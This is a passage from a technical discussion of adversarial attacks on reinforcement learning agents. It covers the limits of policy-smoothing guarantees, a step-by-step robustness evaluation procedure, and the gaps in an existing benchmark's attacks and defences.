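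The budget is the main obstacle to using this guarantee alongside FGST. An attacker who shifts n inputs by ε at each of T steps uses a total budget of B = ε√(nT). For the cartpole test, with four inputs, 200 steps and an attack size of 0.075, this is about 2.1. For B/σ to be 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.1, which is about 120 degrees for the pole's angle, and the game ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees. Policy smoothing is suited to attackers who act rarely or make very small changes, and it guarantees almost nothing against one who shifts every input by ε at every step.

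### An evaluation procedure

A tester who wants more than a single FGST score could proceed as follows, using the same attack sizes and starting conditions throughout.

1. Measure the reward on true observations, for several policies trained from different random starts.
2. Repeat the test with random corners of the box, both redrawn at every step and held fixed for an episode.
3. Run FGST and record how often the agent takes its nominally worst action, and how much value it loses by its own estimate. If FGST rarely changes the action, a good reward under it is weak evidence of robustness.
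4. Run multi-step attacks with several step sizes and random starting points, and check every intermediate observation on the policy.
5. If the agent has a defence, attack the rule it uses to choose actions, going around any part that has no useful gradient.
6. Train an adversary on the total reward, with more than one training run, because a single untuned run can fail badly.
7. Compute whatever guarantee the network's size and the attacker's budget allow, and report it beside the lowest reward under any attack.

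Current tools cover the early steps better than the later ones. Mohan and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents on a lunar landing task and a highway driving task, in 192 combinations of attack and defence. Their library provides FGSM, ten-step PGD and an attack that changes only a few inputs. It repeats each test over several attack sizes and random seeds, and reports the worst episodes as well as the average, which matters for safety. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds the random baseline.

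Such benchmarks fall short on the adaptive step. In Mohan and colleagues' library, an attack receives the observation and the policy but not the defence, which processes the altered observation afterwards. Their best-performing defence averages the last three observations. FGST recomputes its signs at every step, so its shifts may partly cancel in the average. An attacker who knew about the averaging could hold a shift in one direction for three steps and move the average by the full limit. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes attacks that exploit correlations over time in this way, along with the trained adversaries of step 6. A tester could add both to the library, but its three built-in attacks each target only the current step.
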